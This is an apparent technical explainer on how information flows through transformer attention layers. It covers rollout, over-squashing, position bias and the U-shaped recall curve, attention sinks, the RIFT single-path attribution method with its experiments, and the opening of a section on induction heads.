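The mask still affects how the total is divided. In the "Old clocks stop" example, suppose every position spreads its attention evenly over the positions it may read. The table shows each word's rollout score at "stop" after ten layers, for different shares of attention in each layer's output.

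| Share from attention | old | clocks | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.078 | 0.017 |
| 10% | 0.304 | 0.194 | 0.502 |

When we trace back from "stop", each layer shifts some of the weight to earlier words and none to later ones. Weight that reaches the first word, "old", stays there, so with attention alone "old" ends up with almost all of it. If the residual stream is strong, much of the weight stays at "stop", and the middle word has the least.

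### Over-squashing

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, turned this picture into a bound on influence. They borrowed the idea of *over-squashing* from research on graph neural networks, which pass messages between the nodes of a graph. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, explains that if every node has $k$ neighbors, then after $l$ layers a node has to fit information from about $k^l$ nodes into one vector of fixed size. With three neighbors and ten layers, that is 59,049 nodes. Over-squashing can also affect nodes that are close together. If a single edge joins two dense clusters, everything that passes between them has to go through that edge.

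Researchers measure over-squashing by how much a node's vector changes when the input at another node changes slightly. For a transformer, Barbero and colleagues showed that the sensitivity of the final vector $y_n$ to the input vector $x_i$ satisfies

$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_n}{\partial x_i}\right\| \le C \sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } n}\ \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\alpha_\ell}{\beta_\ell}+\delta_\ell\right).$$

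Here $\alpha_\ell$ is the attention weight of the path's step in layer $\ell$, and $\beta_\ell$ represents the effect of normalization. The term $\delta_\ell$ represents the residual stream and is 1 if the path stays at the same position in that layer and 0 if it moves. Lee and Clark's bound has the same structure but is written as a matrix product.

To keep the formula simple, the derivation assumes that normalization is division by a constant and that the attention weights don't depend on the input. Barbero and colleagues note that the derivation could avoid both assumptions, but the formula would be much more complicated. The second assumption leaves out any influence a token has through queries and keys.

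The last token has the fewest paths to the answer, only one, but the paper's formula suggests that this path is also the most reliable. On it, $\delta_\ell$ is always 1, so every factor is at least 1 whatever the heads do. The paper draws a stronger conclusion, that the last token is at a disadvantage because its path survives attention only if the final position attends strongly to itself in every layer.

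### Representational collapse

The same paper describes a second kind of information loss, *representational collapse*, in which two different texts produce nearly the same final vector, whereas rank collapse makes the vectors at different positions of one text alike. Suppose two texts are identical except that the last token appears twice in the second. The final position starts from the same embedding in both, so any difference between the final vectors must come from attention. If that position attends evenly to ten tokens, the last token has a share of 0.10, and a second copy raises this to 0.18. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the second copy raises it only from 0.001 to 0.002.

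Barbero and colleagues proved that the two final vectors become arbitrarily close as the text grows, if the influence of the positional encoding fades with distance. Computers can't store arbitrarily small differences. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Once the two vectors round to the same values, the model must respond to both texts the same way. If the task is to count the repeated token, at least one answer will be wrong.

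An experiment with Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, compared the final vectors for a row of 1s and the same row with an extra 1. The gap between the vectors approached the limit of numerical precision when the rows were about 50 digits long. The gap shrank more slowly when the digits varied, and putting a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart.

### Copying and counting in 2024 models

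Barbero and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5, a leading model at the time, on simple tasks. In one, the model saw a row of 1s with a single 0 at the beginning or end and had to name the digit in that position. Naming the first digit was considerably easier. When the 0 was at the end, Gemini was already incorrectly answering "one" at a length of 300.

The bound offers an explanation, since the first digit has many more paths than the last, but path counting is a poor explanation by itself. Performance improved a great deal when the prompt warned that the digit was not necessarily a 1, and a warning doesn't change the causal mask. Information about the 0 could evidently still reach the answer, so the attention weights must matter at least as much as the number of paths, which is compatible with the bound. The collapse theorem doesn't apply here, because it concerns texts that differ by a repeated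 final token, and this final digit is different from the ones before it.

In the counting tests, Gemini had to add up a row of ones, count the ones in two kinds of sequence, or count how often a word appeared in a sentence. Errors grew rapidly as the input got longer, even when the prompt asked it to work step by step. Gemini's most common answer by far was 100, so it was probably estimating.

Counting is awkward for attention because softmax weights add up to 1, so a head's output reflects proportions, not totals. Without a causal mask or positional encodings, a transformer would represent each digit the same way in "10" as in "1100". The mask and the encodings make these representations differ, but the model still has to learn how to turn those differences into a count.

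Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 7B date from 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models. The collapse proof applies to any newer transformer that meets its conditions, but the input length at which collapse causes problems depends on the number format, the positional encoding and how the tokenizer splits repeated digits. Experiments from 2026 on newer models, including Qwen3-8B, measured influence and recall instead of counting.

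### The U-shaped recall curve

Language models often find information more reliably at the beginning or end of a long input than in the middle. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024) made this effect widely known by having models answer questions from a set of documents. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026), accuracy in those tests followed a U-shaped curve as the relevant document moved through the input, and it dropped severely in the middle for GPT-3.5 and Claude.

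In a 2026 study, Lee and Clark found the same U-shape in a 450-million-parameter model they had trained. They hid a five-digit passkey at different depths in ordinary text and asked the model to repeat it. Recall was weakest toward the middle. The test inputs were 1,216 tokens long, which exceeds the model's training length of 1,024 tokens, so the result doesn't establish a U-shape at lengths the model was trained on.

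Path counts could explain the left side of the U. Barbero and colleagues attributed the right side to training, because recent tokens are usually more useful for predicting the next token and a model can learn to favor them.

### Attention without a residual stream

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the bias toward early tokens in a network of attention layers without residual connections. They proved that as layers are added, the cumulative attention of every position converges exponentially fast on the first token. The proof requires bounded weight matrices, which keep every permitted attention weight above some minimum $\epsilon$. In each layer, every later position therefore puts at least $\epsilon$ of its attention on the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so the weight that reaches it stays there.

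A sliding window slows the convergence of weight on early tokens but doesn't stop it. If every position can read a prefix made up of the first $K$ tokens, the weight converges on that prefix as a group.

Many models make attention fade with distance, which works against this drift. *ALiBi*, a positional method, subtracts a penalty $m$ from the attention score for every position of distance, so that each additional step back multiplies the weight by roughly $e^{-m}$. Wu and colleagues showed that after $L$ layers, the cumulative weight on a token $x$ positions back is proportional, up to constant factors, to

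$$\binom{x+L-1}{L-1}e^{-mx}.$$

The number of paths from an earlier token grows with its distance, while the weight of each path shrinks. The product of the two peaks at a distance of about $x = (L-1)/(e^m-1)$ tokens, where $L$ is the number of layers and $m$ is the penalty per step back. With 28 layers and $m = 0.5$, a single layer reduces the weight by 39% for every step back, yet the cumulative weight across layers is highest about 42 tokens back. More layers move the peak further back, and a larger penalty moves it closer. Rotary encodings have a similar but weaker effect under the conditions of their proof.

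To test the theory, Wu and colleagues trained small attention networks to find the label of a matching item among eight item–label pairs. When the correct item was equally likely to be anywhere, deeper networks favored early items more strongly, as predicted. A U-shaped curve appeared only when the training data put the answer at the first or last position. This weakens the case that architecture alone produces the U, though the networks were tiny and their inputs were only 17 items long.

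### What residual connections change

Trained language models don't collapse onto the first token as the theory predicts. Wu and colleagues identified this discrepancy as an open problem, and two studies from 2026 traced it to the theory's omission of the residual stream.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, used a version of rollout in which the share of attention, $\lambda_t$, can differ from layer to layer:

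$$R_t = (1-\lambda_t)I + \lambda_t A_t.$$

They proved that the causal mask shifts cumulative weight toward early tokens as layers are added, while a stronger residual stream shifts it toward recent ones. Positional encodings that favor nearby tokens also shift it toward recent tokens. These results assume that later positions attend to later tokens on average, which was very nearly true in the models they examined.

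Collapse can still happen with a residual stream. If $\lambda_t$ stays at a fixed value such as one half, the share of weight on the first token approaches 100% as the number of layers grows. The model avoids collapse only if the attention shares shrink fast enough for their infinite sum to be finite. Real models have a limited number of layers, so the useful question is how close they get to collapse.

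Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda_t$ in ten pretrained models from the relative sizes of the attention output and the residual stream. They compared the resulting profile of predicted influence with each token's measured influence, which they calculated from the gradient of the predicted token's probability. The table shows, for four of the models, how far the predicted influence would have to move on average to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length.

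| Model | Measured shares | Fixed share of one half | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.03 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| MPT-7B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.09 with measured shares, 0.60 with Abnar and Zuidema's fixed, equal split between attention and the residual stream, and 0.62 with attention only. The equal split was therefore hardly better than leaving the residual stream out. In the 256-token texts used for the table, a distance of 0.09 is an error of about 23 tokens, and 0.60 is about 150.

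For the ALiBi models, including Falcon and MPT, these predictions used attention patterns based only on the mask and the distance penalty, without any content. Their close fit is strong evidence that structure shapes the average profile. The evidence is weaker for the Qwen models because their attention patterns came from the trained network and took its value and output matrices into account. Herasimchyk and colleagues also strengthened or weakened the attention output in six models, and the theory correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons.

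Chowdhury objects that measured attention shares are a product of training, so they can't show what the architecture does by itself. His study starts with untrained networks, where queries and keys are random and their dot products are close to zero on average. Position $i$ therefore gives each token it can attend to a weight of about $1/i$. Rotary encodings make no difference at this stage, because rotating random vectors leaves them just as random.

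With this uniform attention, he derived the influence of a token at relative position $x$, where 0 is the start of a very long text and 1 the end. Without a residual stream, the density after $H$ layers is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac{1}{x}\right)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, the density is 1 everywhere, which means an even spread, but with more layers it rises without limit toward the start. Adding the residual stream mixes the densities for different numbers of layers and puts a separate spike on the final token. The formula closely matched the measured influence in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.99.

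Chowdhury's description of the middle as a "factorial dead zone" of order $1/(H-1)!$ greatly overstates the problem. Without the residual stream, his formula gives a density of about $10^{-26}$ halfway through the text in a 24-layer model. But if attention supplies a tenth of each layer's output, the full formula gives 0.46, which is nearly half of an even share. The final token has about 160 times an even share in a text of 2,048 tokens. His measurements are also much closer to the full formula's result, with the highest influence about 100 times the lowest before training and 1,000 times after it.

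In all three theories, masking favors the beginning of a text, and the bias grows with depth. In the two that include residual connections, these connections protect the end. This does not fully explain the right side of the recall curve, because the residual stream protects only the final token, and in a document test the last document may lie many tokens before it. In Chowdhury's pretrained model, high influence extended over the last 10–15% of the text, which he attributes to training. The explanation therefore also needs the learned preference for recent tokens that Barbero and colleagues describe.

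### Attention sinks

Trained models put large amounts of unneeded attention on the first few tokens, which researchers call *attention sinks*. Wu and colleagues connect these sinks to the structure of the mask, because only the first token can send information to every position. In experiments they cite, a model with a sliding window formed its sink on the first token of the whole text, not on the first token in each window. When several tokens formed a shared prefix, all of them became sinks.

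The sink's location fits the theory, but a sink is a large weight in a single layer, while the theory concerns weights multiplied over many layers. Chowdhury claims that his formula reveals the true origin of sinks, but it assumes uniform attention, so the network it describes has a strong cumulative bias toward the first token and no sink. Something in training has to turn that bias into a sink. Softmax contributes, since replacing it with a function that allows zero weights reduces the effect, according to work that Wu and colleagues cite.

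In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues argued that attention sinks are useful because they limit mixing. Suppose a head gives 0.95 of its attention to a first token whose value vector is almost zero. The remaining tokens share a weight of only 0.05, so the head's output is close to zero and barely changes the vector at the current position. This slows both over-squashing and the drift of all vectors toward one another. Rollout, which ignores value vectors, would count the weight of 0.95 as a large contribution from the first token.

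### Reweighting the indirect paths

Lee and Clark looked at the paths between any two tokens, not just those ending at the last position. They call the indirect paths a *runway*. They are concerned that information shared by all the tokens along a runway builds up and no head can respond to it.

Suppose earlier layers have added the same vector $c$ to every token that a head can read. For a given query, this changes every attention score by the same amount, and softmax ignores a constant added to all scores. The weights stay the same. But they add up to 1, so the head passes on the full value of $c$:

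$$\sum_j A_{ij}(x_j+c)W_V = \sum_j A_{ij}x_jW_V + cW_V.$$

The value matrix could still filter out $c$, so the argument applies only to the choice of where to attend.

Their remedy reduces a token's direct weight if the runway already seems to contain it. For a reading position $d$ and an earlier token $m$, they compute

$$r_{dm} = \sigma(h_{d-1}\cdot h_m),$$

where $h_{d-1}$ is the vector just before $d$ and $\sigma$ squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. They multiply the attention weight by $1-r_{dm}$ and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again. The position itself and its immediate predecessor keep their full weights before rescaling. For example, suppose "stopped" gives 0.4 to "old", 0.3 to "clock" and 0.3 to itself. If "clock" closely resembles "old" and $r$ is 0.75, the weight on "old" falls to 0.1 and the rescaled weights are 0.14, 0.43 and 0.43.

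Lee and Clark trained standard and reweighted models with 50 to 750 million parameters on 20 billion tokens. The reweighting adds no parameters because it reuses the value vectors of an existing head. At the training length, it lowered the prediction loss by only about 0.02. On a collection of books, the reduction grew from 0.03 at the training length to 0.24 at twice that length.

The difference was largest on the passkey test. With inputs of 1,280 tokens, the reweighted model recalled more than 60% of the passkeys and the standard model fewer than 20%. At 1,216 tokens, the U-shaped curve disappeared. The reweighted model scored 0.1 to 1.5 points higher on four of the five reasoning tests and 0.9 points lower on the fifth.

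These gains came with a 31% drop in training throughput, so a standard model could have processed about 45% more text in the same time. Text generation was 10% slower and used 14% more peak memory.

The experiment is also indirect evidence about runways, because two vectors can be similar when their words have similar meanings, even if neither received information from the other. Lee and Clark got comparable results when they replaced $h_{d-1}$ with an average of all the preceding tokens, so the benefit may come from discouraging redundant reads in general. Favoring nearby tokens alone was not enough, since models with ALiBi did worse than the reweighted ones.

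### From bounds to trained models

The bound from Barbero and colleagues, like Lee and Clark's, is only an upper limit, so it can't establish that an early token has more influence than a late one. It is also loose, because its constant $C$ contains a factor for the MLP in each layer. If each factor is 2, 28 layers multiply the bound by about 268 million.

A more basic limitation is that the path sum holds the attention weights fixed. If a trained head gives a weight of 0.9 to a relevant name in the middle of a text, that one direct path may outweigh all the indirect ones. Like rollout, the path sum leaves out a word's influence on the attention weights themselves. In Chowdhury's untrained network that influence is negligible. When he trained the network, sharp peaks appeared within about 50 steps. In the fully pretrained model, he found peaks at the boundaries between documents, so influence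 depended on content as well as position.

The measurements from 2026 answer part of the objection, because they show that the U-shape in influence is not only a product of the simplified mathematics. Herasimchyk and colleagues, like Chowdhury, computed gradients in trained models. These gradients include changes in the attention weights, and the average profile was still high at both ends. Herasimchyk and colleagues also found support in a test that blanked out tokens instead of using gradients.

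But an average over many texts can be low in the middle even if the model uses the middle well when the task requires it. In ordinary text, the next word usually depends most on recent words, so those words should have more influence in a good model. Neither study connected its influence profiles to accuracy on a recall task, and both acknowledge this gap. Hsieh and colleagues came closer in 2024. They estimated the part of a model's attention that depended only on position and subtracted it, which significantly improved the model's use of information in the middle. This suggests that the attention weights themselves contribute to the problem, and a theory based on uniform attention leaves them out.

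Chowdhury argues that the architecture also makes the problem hard to train away, because middle positions receive a weaker learning signal. But a transformer uses the same query, key and value matrices at every position, so a head that learns to match a name near the end of a text can apply what it learned to names in the middle. Wu and colleagues' experiments with small networks give some reason to expect this. The networks all had the same causal mask, but they showed a U-shaped recall curve only when the training data rewarded attention to both ends.

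## Scoring a token by its single strongest path

Early tokens have so many paths to the final position that adding up all the paths may mostly measure a token's position in the sequence. *RIFT*, an October preprint by Jin, Dong and Li (2026), instead scores each token by its single strongest path. It treats the attention graph as an electrical circuit, in which a strong attention weight is a low-resistance connection and a weak one is a bottleneck.

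### Resistance along a path

RIFT uses the same graph and corrected weights as rollout and flow. An edge with weight $c$ has a resistance of $1/c$. The resistances along a path add up, as they do for components wired in series, and a token's score is the inverse of its lowest total:

$$\text{RIFT}(s) = \frac{1}{\min_P \sum_{e \in P} 1/c_e}.$$

In "Old clocks stop", three paths lead from "old" to the final vector at "stop". The first goes through "clocks" with weights of 0.25 and 0.3, so its resistance is 1/0.25 + 1/0.3 = 7.33. The second stays at "old" in layer 1 and moves to "stop" in layer 2, with weights of 1 and 0.1 and a resistance of 11. The third moves to "stop" in layer 1 and stays there in layer 2, with weights of 0.1 and 0.6 and a resistance of 11.67. The indirect path through "clocks" has the lowest resistance, so "old" scores 1/7.33, or 0.136.

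A real model has far too many paths to list, so RIFT finds the best one by *dynamic programming*, which solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones. It works backward from the answer position $t$, the last position in the prompt. Let $B_\ell(j)$ be the lowest resistance from position $j$ after layer $\ell$ to position $t$ after the last layer. At the last layer, this is 0 for $t$ and infinite for every other position. Each earlier layer follows from the one after it:

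$$B_{\ell-1}(j) = \min_{i \ge j}\left[\frac{1}{c_\ell(i,j)} + B_\ell(i)\right].$$

For the three-word example, the results are:

| Position | After layer 2 | After layer 1 | At the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | ∞ | 10 | 7.33 |
| clocks | ∞ | 3.33 | 4.67 |
| stop | 0 | 1.67 | 3.33 |

To fill in the last entry for "old", the program compares 1 + 10, 4 + 3.33 and 10 + 1.67 and keeps the smallest. It doesn't need to re-examine the paths beyond layer 1, because the middle column already contains the smallest total for the rest of the path from each position. One backward pass gives the exact score of every token, and recording the option kept at each step also gives the path. For 300 tokens and 28 layers, this takes about 1.3 million comparisons.

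### Comparing the scores with token replacements

Jin and colleagues tested RIFT on three Qwen3 models with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and on the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Most prompts were artificial lookup tasks with a single letter as the answer. The simplest task lists records such as "river: M" among filler text and asks for the value of one key. A two-hop version links the key to a word and that word to a letter. In a third task, each key appears twice with different values, and the model must give the first. The remaining prompts were SQuAD questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, each with a one-word answer.

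For each prompt, they replaced 12 tokens, one at a time, with a random token of the same kind, such as another letter or filler word. They measured how much each replacement changed the model's preference for the correct letter over a letter that was not a value in the prompt. For SQuAD, they used the change in the log-probability of the answer. They tried two different replacements for each token and used the average size of the two changes to measure its influence. The main result is the rank correlation between a score and this measure over the 12 tokens, averaged over prompts.

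In the exploratory stage of the experiment, Jin and colleagues intended to use *effective resistance*, which uses all paths at once, but the single best path predicted influence far better. They then fixed the code, the sample sizes and a decision rule before measuring influence in 576 new prompts, divided into nine datasets of 64. The rule required RIFT to beat rollout, flow and a token's closeness to the answer in every dataset, with the 95% confidence interval for each difference above zero.

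RIFT passed all 27 comparisons. Its correlation with the measured influence ranged from 0.52 to 0.68 across datasets, and no baseline exceeded 0.37 on any of them. The table groups the same prompts by task.

| Task | Prompts | RIFT | Closeness | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop lookup | 283 | 0.55 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Two-hop lookup | 34 | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.03 | −0.50 |
| First of two values | 131 | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.21 | −0.04 |
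| SQuAD | 128 | 0.68 | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Closeness did well on two-hop lookups because those prompts put the filler text first and the relevant records just before the question.

A correlation of 0.6 is better than it may seem, because the effect of replacing a token depends partly on which token goes in. The effects of the two replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71. RIFT's correlation with the effect of a single replacement was 0.48 to 0.63, or 77% to 96% as high.

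RIFT is also fast, scoring every token in 0.9 to 3.4 milliseconds on one processor thread. Replacing every token in a SQuAD prompt took 4.4 seconds for the smaller Qwen3 model and 11.4 seconds for Llama, even on a graphics card. However, RIFT needs the full attention weights from every layer, and the fast attention software that most systems use doesn't return them.

Much of RIFT's correlation with influence on the artificial tasks comes from finding the right record. A score that only marked the tokens of the relevant records, using knowledge that RIFT doesn't have, reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33, although replacing those tokens had small, noisy effects. On SQuAD, RIFT did more than locate the answer. It beat a score that marked the answer word and nearby question words, and its correlation on the remaining tokens was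 still 0.44 and 0.42.

The advantage also depends on how one defines influence. When Jin and colleagues measured it with gradients instead of replacements, rollout equaled or beat RIFT on two of the seven artificial datasets. Gradients measure the response to a tiny change in a vector. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) explains that this can mislead, because if the output is nearly flat around the current input, the gradient is close to zero even if a larger change to the token would alter the answer. Replacement is a better test of whether the answer depends on a particular word.

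### Why adding up paths mostly measures position

*Graph Transformers Dream of Electric Flow* (2024) describes effective resistance, a standard quantity in circuit theory, as the voltage drop needed to send one unit of current from one node to another. The current can spread over every path, so adding a parallel path can only lower the resistance. Jin and colleagues let current move only forward through the layers and use the inverse of the resulting resistance as the score.

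In "Old clocks stop", the three paths from "old" share no edges, so its score is the sum of the inverses of their resistances, 0.313. "Stop" has only one path, with a resistance of 3.33, and scores 0.3. "Old" therefore ranks above "stop", although its best path has more than twice the resistance of the path from "stop". The table shows all the path scores for this example, including two more that use a single path.

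| Score | old | clocks | stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIFT | 0.136 | 0.214 | 0.300 |
| Widest path (largest bottleneck) | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Highest product of weights | 0.10 | 0.225 | 0.36 |
| Inverse of effective resistance | 0.313 | 0.414 | 0.300 |
| Rollout | 0.235 | 0.405 | 0.36 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

All three single-path scores rank "stop" first and "old" last. Of the scores that add up paths, only flow ranks "stop" first, tied with "clocks".

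To separate the effect of position from the effect of content, Jin and colleagues considered a graph in which every edge has the same weight $c$. No token then has any advantage except its place in the text. For a token $d$ positions before the answer in a model with $L$ layers, where $L$ is at least 2, they proved that

- RIFT gives every token the same score, $c/L$, because every path has $L$ edges;
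- flow gives a score of $c(d+1)$;
- the inverse of effective resistance lies between $c(d+1)/L$ and $c(d+1)$, and never falls as the token moves further back;
- rollout gives $c^L$ times the number of paths.

The result for flow comes from counting routes that share no edges. Information can leave the token in the first layer for any of the $d+1$ positions from the token to the answer, stay there through the middle layers, and move to the answer position in the last layer. Each of these routes adds $c$ to the flow, so a token 99 positions back gets 100 times the flow of the token at the answer position. Rollout grows much faster with distance because it counts every path, including those that share edges. The result for effective resistance confirms a conjecture that Lee made in 2025.

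Real attention weights are not equal, and the weights with which a position reads must add up to 1. Flow still favors early tokens, because everything that reaches the answer position has to enter it in the last layer. A token at position $s$ can use only the last-layer edges from positions $s$ to $t$, so

$$\text{flow}(s) \le \sum_{j=s}^{t} c_L(t,j).$$

Moving $s$ earlier adds terms to the sum and removes none. In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, flow exactly equaled this limit. The flow scores were therefore running totals of the last layer's weights, which necessarily rank tokens from earliest to latest, and earlier layers had no effect on them.

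Across the three Qwen3 models, flow ranked the tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. The tendency was weaker in Llama, where correlations between flow and closeness to the answer ranged from −0.67 to −0.55. A negative correlation means that earlier tokens score higher. The next table shows results for the two 1.7-billion-parameter models in the exploratory stage.

| Score | Closeness, base model | Closeness, tuned model | Influence, base model | Influence, tuned model |
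|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Effective resistance | −0.96 | −0.91 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Rollout | −0.73 | −0.60 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Widest path | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| RIFT | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The bias toward early tokens appears within a few layers. When Jin and colleagues kept only the first two layers of the graph, the correlation between effective resistance and closeness was −0.50, and it was −0.79 when they kept four. Rollout's correlation with closeness was 0.59 with two layers, so it favored later tokens at that depth, but it was −0.66 with all layers included.

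A further test replaced the attention weights with gradient-based measures of how strongly each position's vector responds to the others. Effective resistance then ranked the tokens almost exactly as it did when every edge had the same weight, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. The number of paths affected the ranking so much that differences in connection strength hardly changed it. In a four-layer model trained from scratch, the same gradient-based graph gave a correlation with closeness of only −0.16, so the bias also depends on how widely each position spreads its weight.

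Jin and colleagues used rollout and flow as baselines without the corrections for position that had been proposed for decoders by both Abnar and Zuidema, and Metzger and colleagues, although the baselines' inventors had advised against using them this way. Normalizing might not fix flow, though. Where the scores are running totals of the last layer's weights, dividing each by the number of positions it covers would give the average weight over the positions from that token to the end of the prompt, which is not very informative about the token itself.

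They also did not test rollout with the measured attention shares that Herasimchyk and colleagues used in place of the equal split. In the RIFT experiments, influence had almost no rank correlation with distance from the answer. This is compatible with the U-shaped averages in that earlier work, because a rank correlation can be near zero for a U-shaped curve, and the artificial prompts put the relevant record in many different places.

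### Other ways to score one path

The idea of a single best path is older than RIFT. In *Multi-Layer Attention-Based Explainability via Transformers for Tabular Data*, Treviño Gavito, Klabjan and Utke (2023) looked for the path with the highest product of weights to explain predictions from tables of data. Maximizing this product is equivalent to minimizing the sum of $-\log c$ over the path's edges. A weight of 0.01 adds 4.6 to that sum but 100 to the resistance, so resistance penalizes one very weak link much more. The two methods choose different paths for "old" in "Old clocks stop". The one-hop path with weights of 1 and 0.1 has the highest product, while the two-hop path with weights of 0.25 and 0.3 has the lowest resistance.

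After the main test, Jin and colleagues compared RIFT with the highest product and two other simple scores on the same prompts. One is the weight of the weakest edge on the *widest path*, which is the path whose weakest edge is as strong as possible. The other, the strongest single weight, is the largest attention weight from the answer position to the token in any layer and doesn't depend on paths.

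| Score | RIFT's lead in correlation | Datasets with a clear lead for RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Widest path | −0.01 to 0.06 | 5 of 9 |
| Highest product | 0.01 to 0.10 | 7 of 9 |
| Strongest single weight | 0.03 to 0.20 | 8 of 9 |

These leads are much smaller than those over rollout and flow. The evidence that one path predicts influence better than the sum of all paths is strong, at least for these tasks. The evidence for scoring that path by resistance is weaker, because the widest path did about as well in four datasets and these comparisons were not planned in advance. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that resistance works because content travels along a few strong routes, whose bottlenecks limit how much arrives.

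They also tried including the lengths of the value vectors, which had worked better than attention weights alone in earlier work. This made little difference on the artificial tasks and lowered the correlations on SQuAD from 0.68 to 0.57 and from 0.67 to 0.65.

### One hop to the answer

For the token that held the answer, the best path made a single hop in 94–100% of prompts. Information stayed at that token's position for some number of layers, moved once to the answer position and stayed there. If $A$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads and the hop happens in layer $\ell$, the resistance of such a path is

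$$\sum_{k<\ell}\frac{2}{1+A^k_{ss}} + \frac{2}{A^\ell_{ts}} + \sum_{k>\ell}\frac{2}{1+A^k_{tt}}.$$

Staying in place adds between 1 and 2 to a path's length at each layer, and a hop adds at least 2. In a 28-layer model, a path with one hop has 27 stays, which add between 27 and 54 in total, while a hop with an average weight of 0.05 adds 40. How much a token attends to itself can therefore matter nearly as much as how much the answer position attends to it, which may be why RIFT and the strongest single weight sometimes rank tokens differently.

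A path with more than one hop can still have the shortest distance under this formula. Two hops with weights of 0.2 have a total distance of 20, while one hop with a weight of 0.05 has a distance of 40. But averaging over heads can hide a route that depends on a single specialized head. In a layer with 16 heads, a head that gives one token all its attention adds only 0.0625 to the average, so that hop has a distance of at least 32 if the other heads give that token no attention. Two such hops have a distance of 64, and a direct read with an average weight of about 0.032 or more would have a shorter distance even if no head relied on it.

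On the artificial tasks, the hop usually happened at the same depth within each model. It was most often in layer 20 of 28 in both 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, and in layer 25 of 36 in the larger one. Of the 320 Qwen3 prompts, 87% had the hop in exactly their model's most common layer, and 99% had it within one layer of that. Llama was less consistent, with 51% of prompts having the hop in its most common layer, 16 of 28. On SQuAD the depth varied more, with a median layer of 20.5 for Qwen3 and 19 for Llama.

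Jin and colleagues suggest that the answer position reads the retrieved value in this layer, which would fit other studies' reports of *retrieval heads*, a small number of heads that copy relevant text. They did not test this causally. One such test would block the answer position from reading the token in that layer and check whether the model still answers correctly.

Even if the layer is right, the model may have needed more than one step to find an answer that arrived by a one-hop path. In a two-hop lookup, the model has to connect the key to a word and the word to a letter before it can tell which letter to read. Much of that work may affect only the attention queries and keys that direct the last read. Like rollout and flow, RIFT takes the resulting attention weights as given, so it can find the letter's route without showing how the model chose the letter.

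### Beyond short lookups

The prompts in the RIFT experiments had at most 307 tokens, and the models had at most 4 billion parameters. Of the 576 prompts, 448 were artificial, and every answer was a single token. The SQuAD results include only questions the models answered correctly, 72% of those tried for Qwen3 and 43% for Llama. Relevant words made up a larger share of the 12 scored tokens than of the prompts, which favors methods that are good at finding the relevant passage.

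Results in *AtMan* (2023) also cast doubt on rollout in decoders. An adapted version of rollout found relevant text in SQuAD with an average precision of 23.1, compared with 73.7 for a method that suppresses attention to each token and measures the effect. However, Jin and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.5 between rollout and patching in another setting, and attribute their own lower figures to prompts in which the relevant record could be anywhere.

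Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, but not RIFT, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They compared the probability of the correct answer when the model kept only the highest-ranked tokens with its probability when those tokens were missing. A larger difference means a better ranking. Mean attention is the average attention weight from the last position to each token over the whole model. The last row is their own method, which also traces influence through queries and keys.

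| Method | SQuAD | Factual recall | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 1.8 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Rollout | 28.9 | 2.5 | 7.1 |
| Mean attention | 72.4 | 19.2 | 11.5 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 74.8 | 28.1 | 30.2 |

On SQuAD, the direct reads from the last position were nearly as informative as the best method, as expected if the answer usually arrives in one hop. They did much worse on film reviews, where many words contribute to the judgment, and on factual recall, where the answer comes from the model's weights rather than the prompt. RIFT depends mainly on the same direct reads, so its high correlations may not hold on those tasks.

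No one seems to have independently replicated RIFT or published criticism of it yet. Jin and colleagues disclose that they used AI tools to help write the experiment code and draft the paper, and say they checked all the reported numbers against their records.

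## Copying from earlier text with induction heads and retrieval heads

RIFT can trace an answer back to the token it came from, but it can't show why the model read that token. Researchers have worked out both the source and the reason for one simple kind of copying. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", an *induction head* at the second A reads B and makes it more likely as the next token. For example, after "blue kite red ball blue", it makes "kite" more likely.

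### How two heads complete a pattern

Elhage and colleagues found the mechanism in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs. In layer 1, a *previous-token head* at each position reads the position just before it and adds that token's identity to the stream, so the vector at "kite" also records that "blue" came before it. In layer 2, the induction head at the final "blue" uses "blue" as its query. Its keys come from the part of each vector that records the preceding token, so the key at "kite" matches. The head then moves "kite" to the final position.

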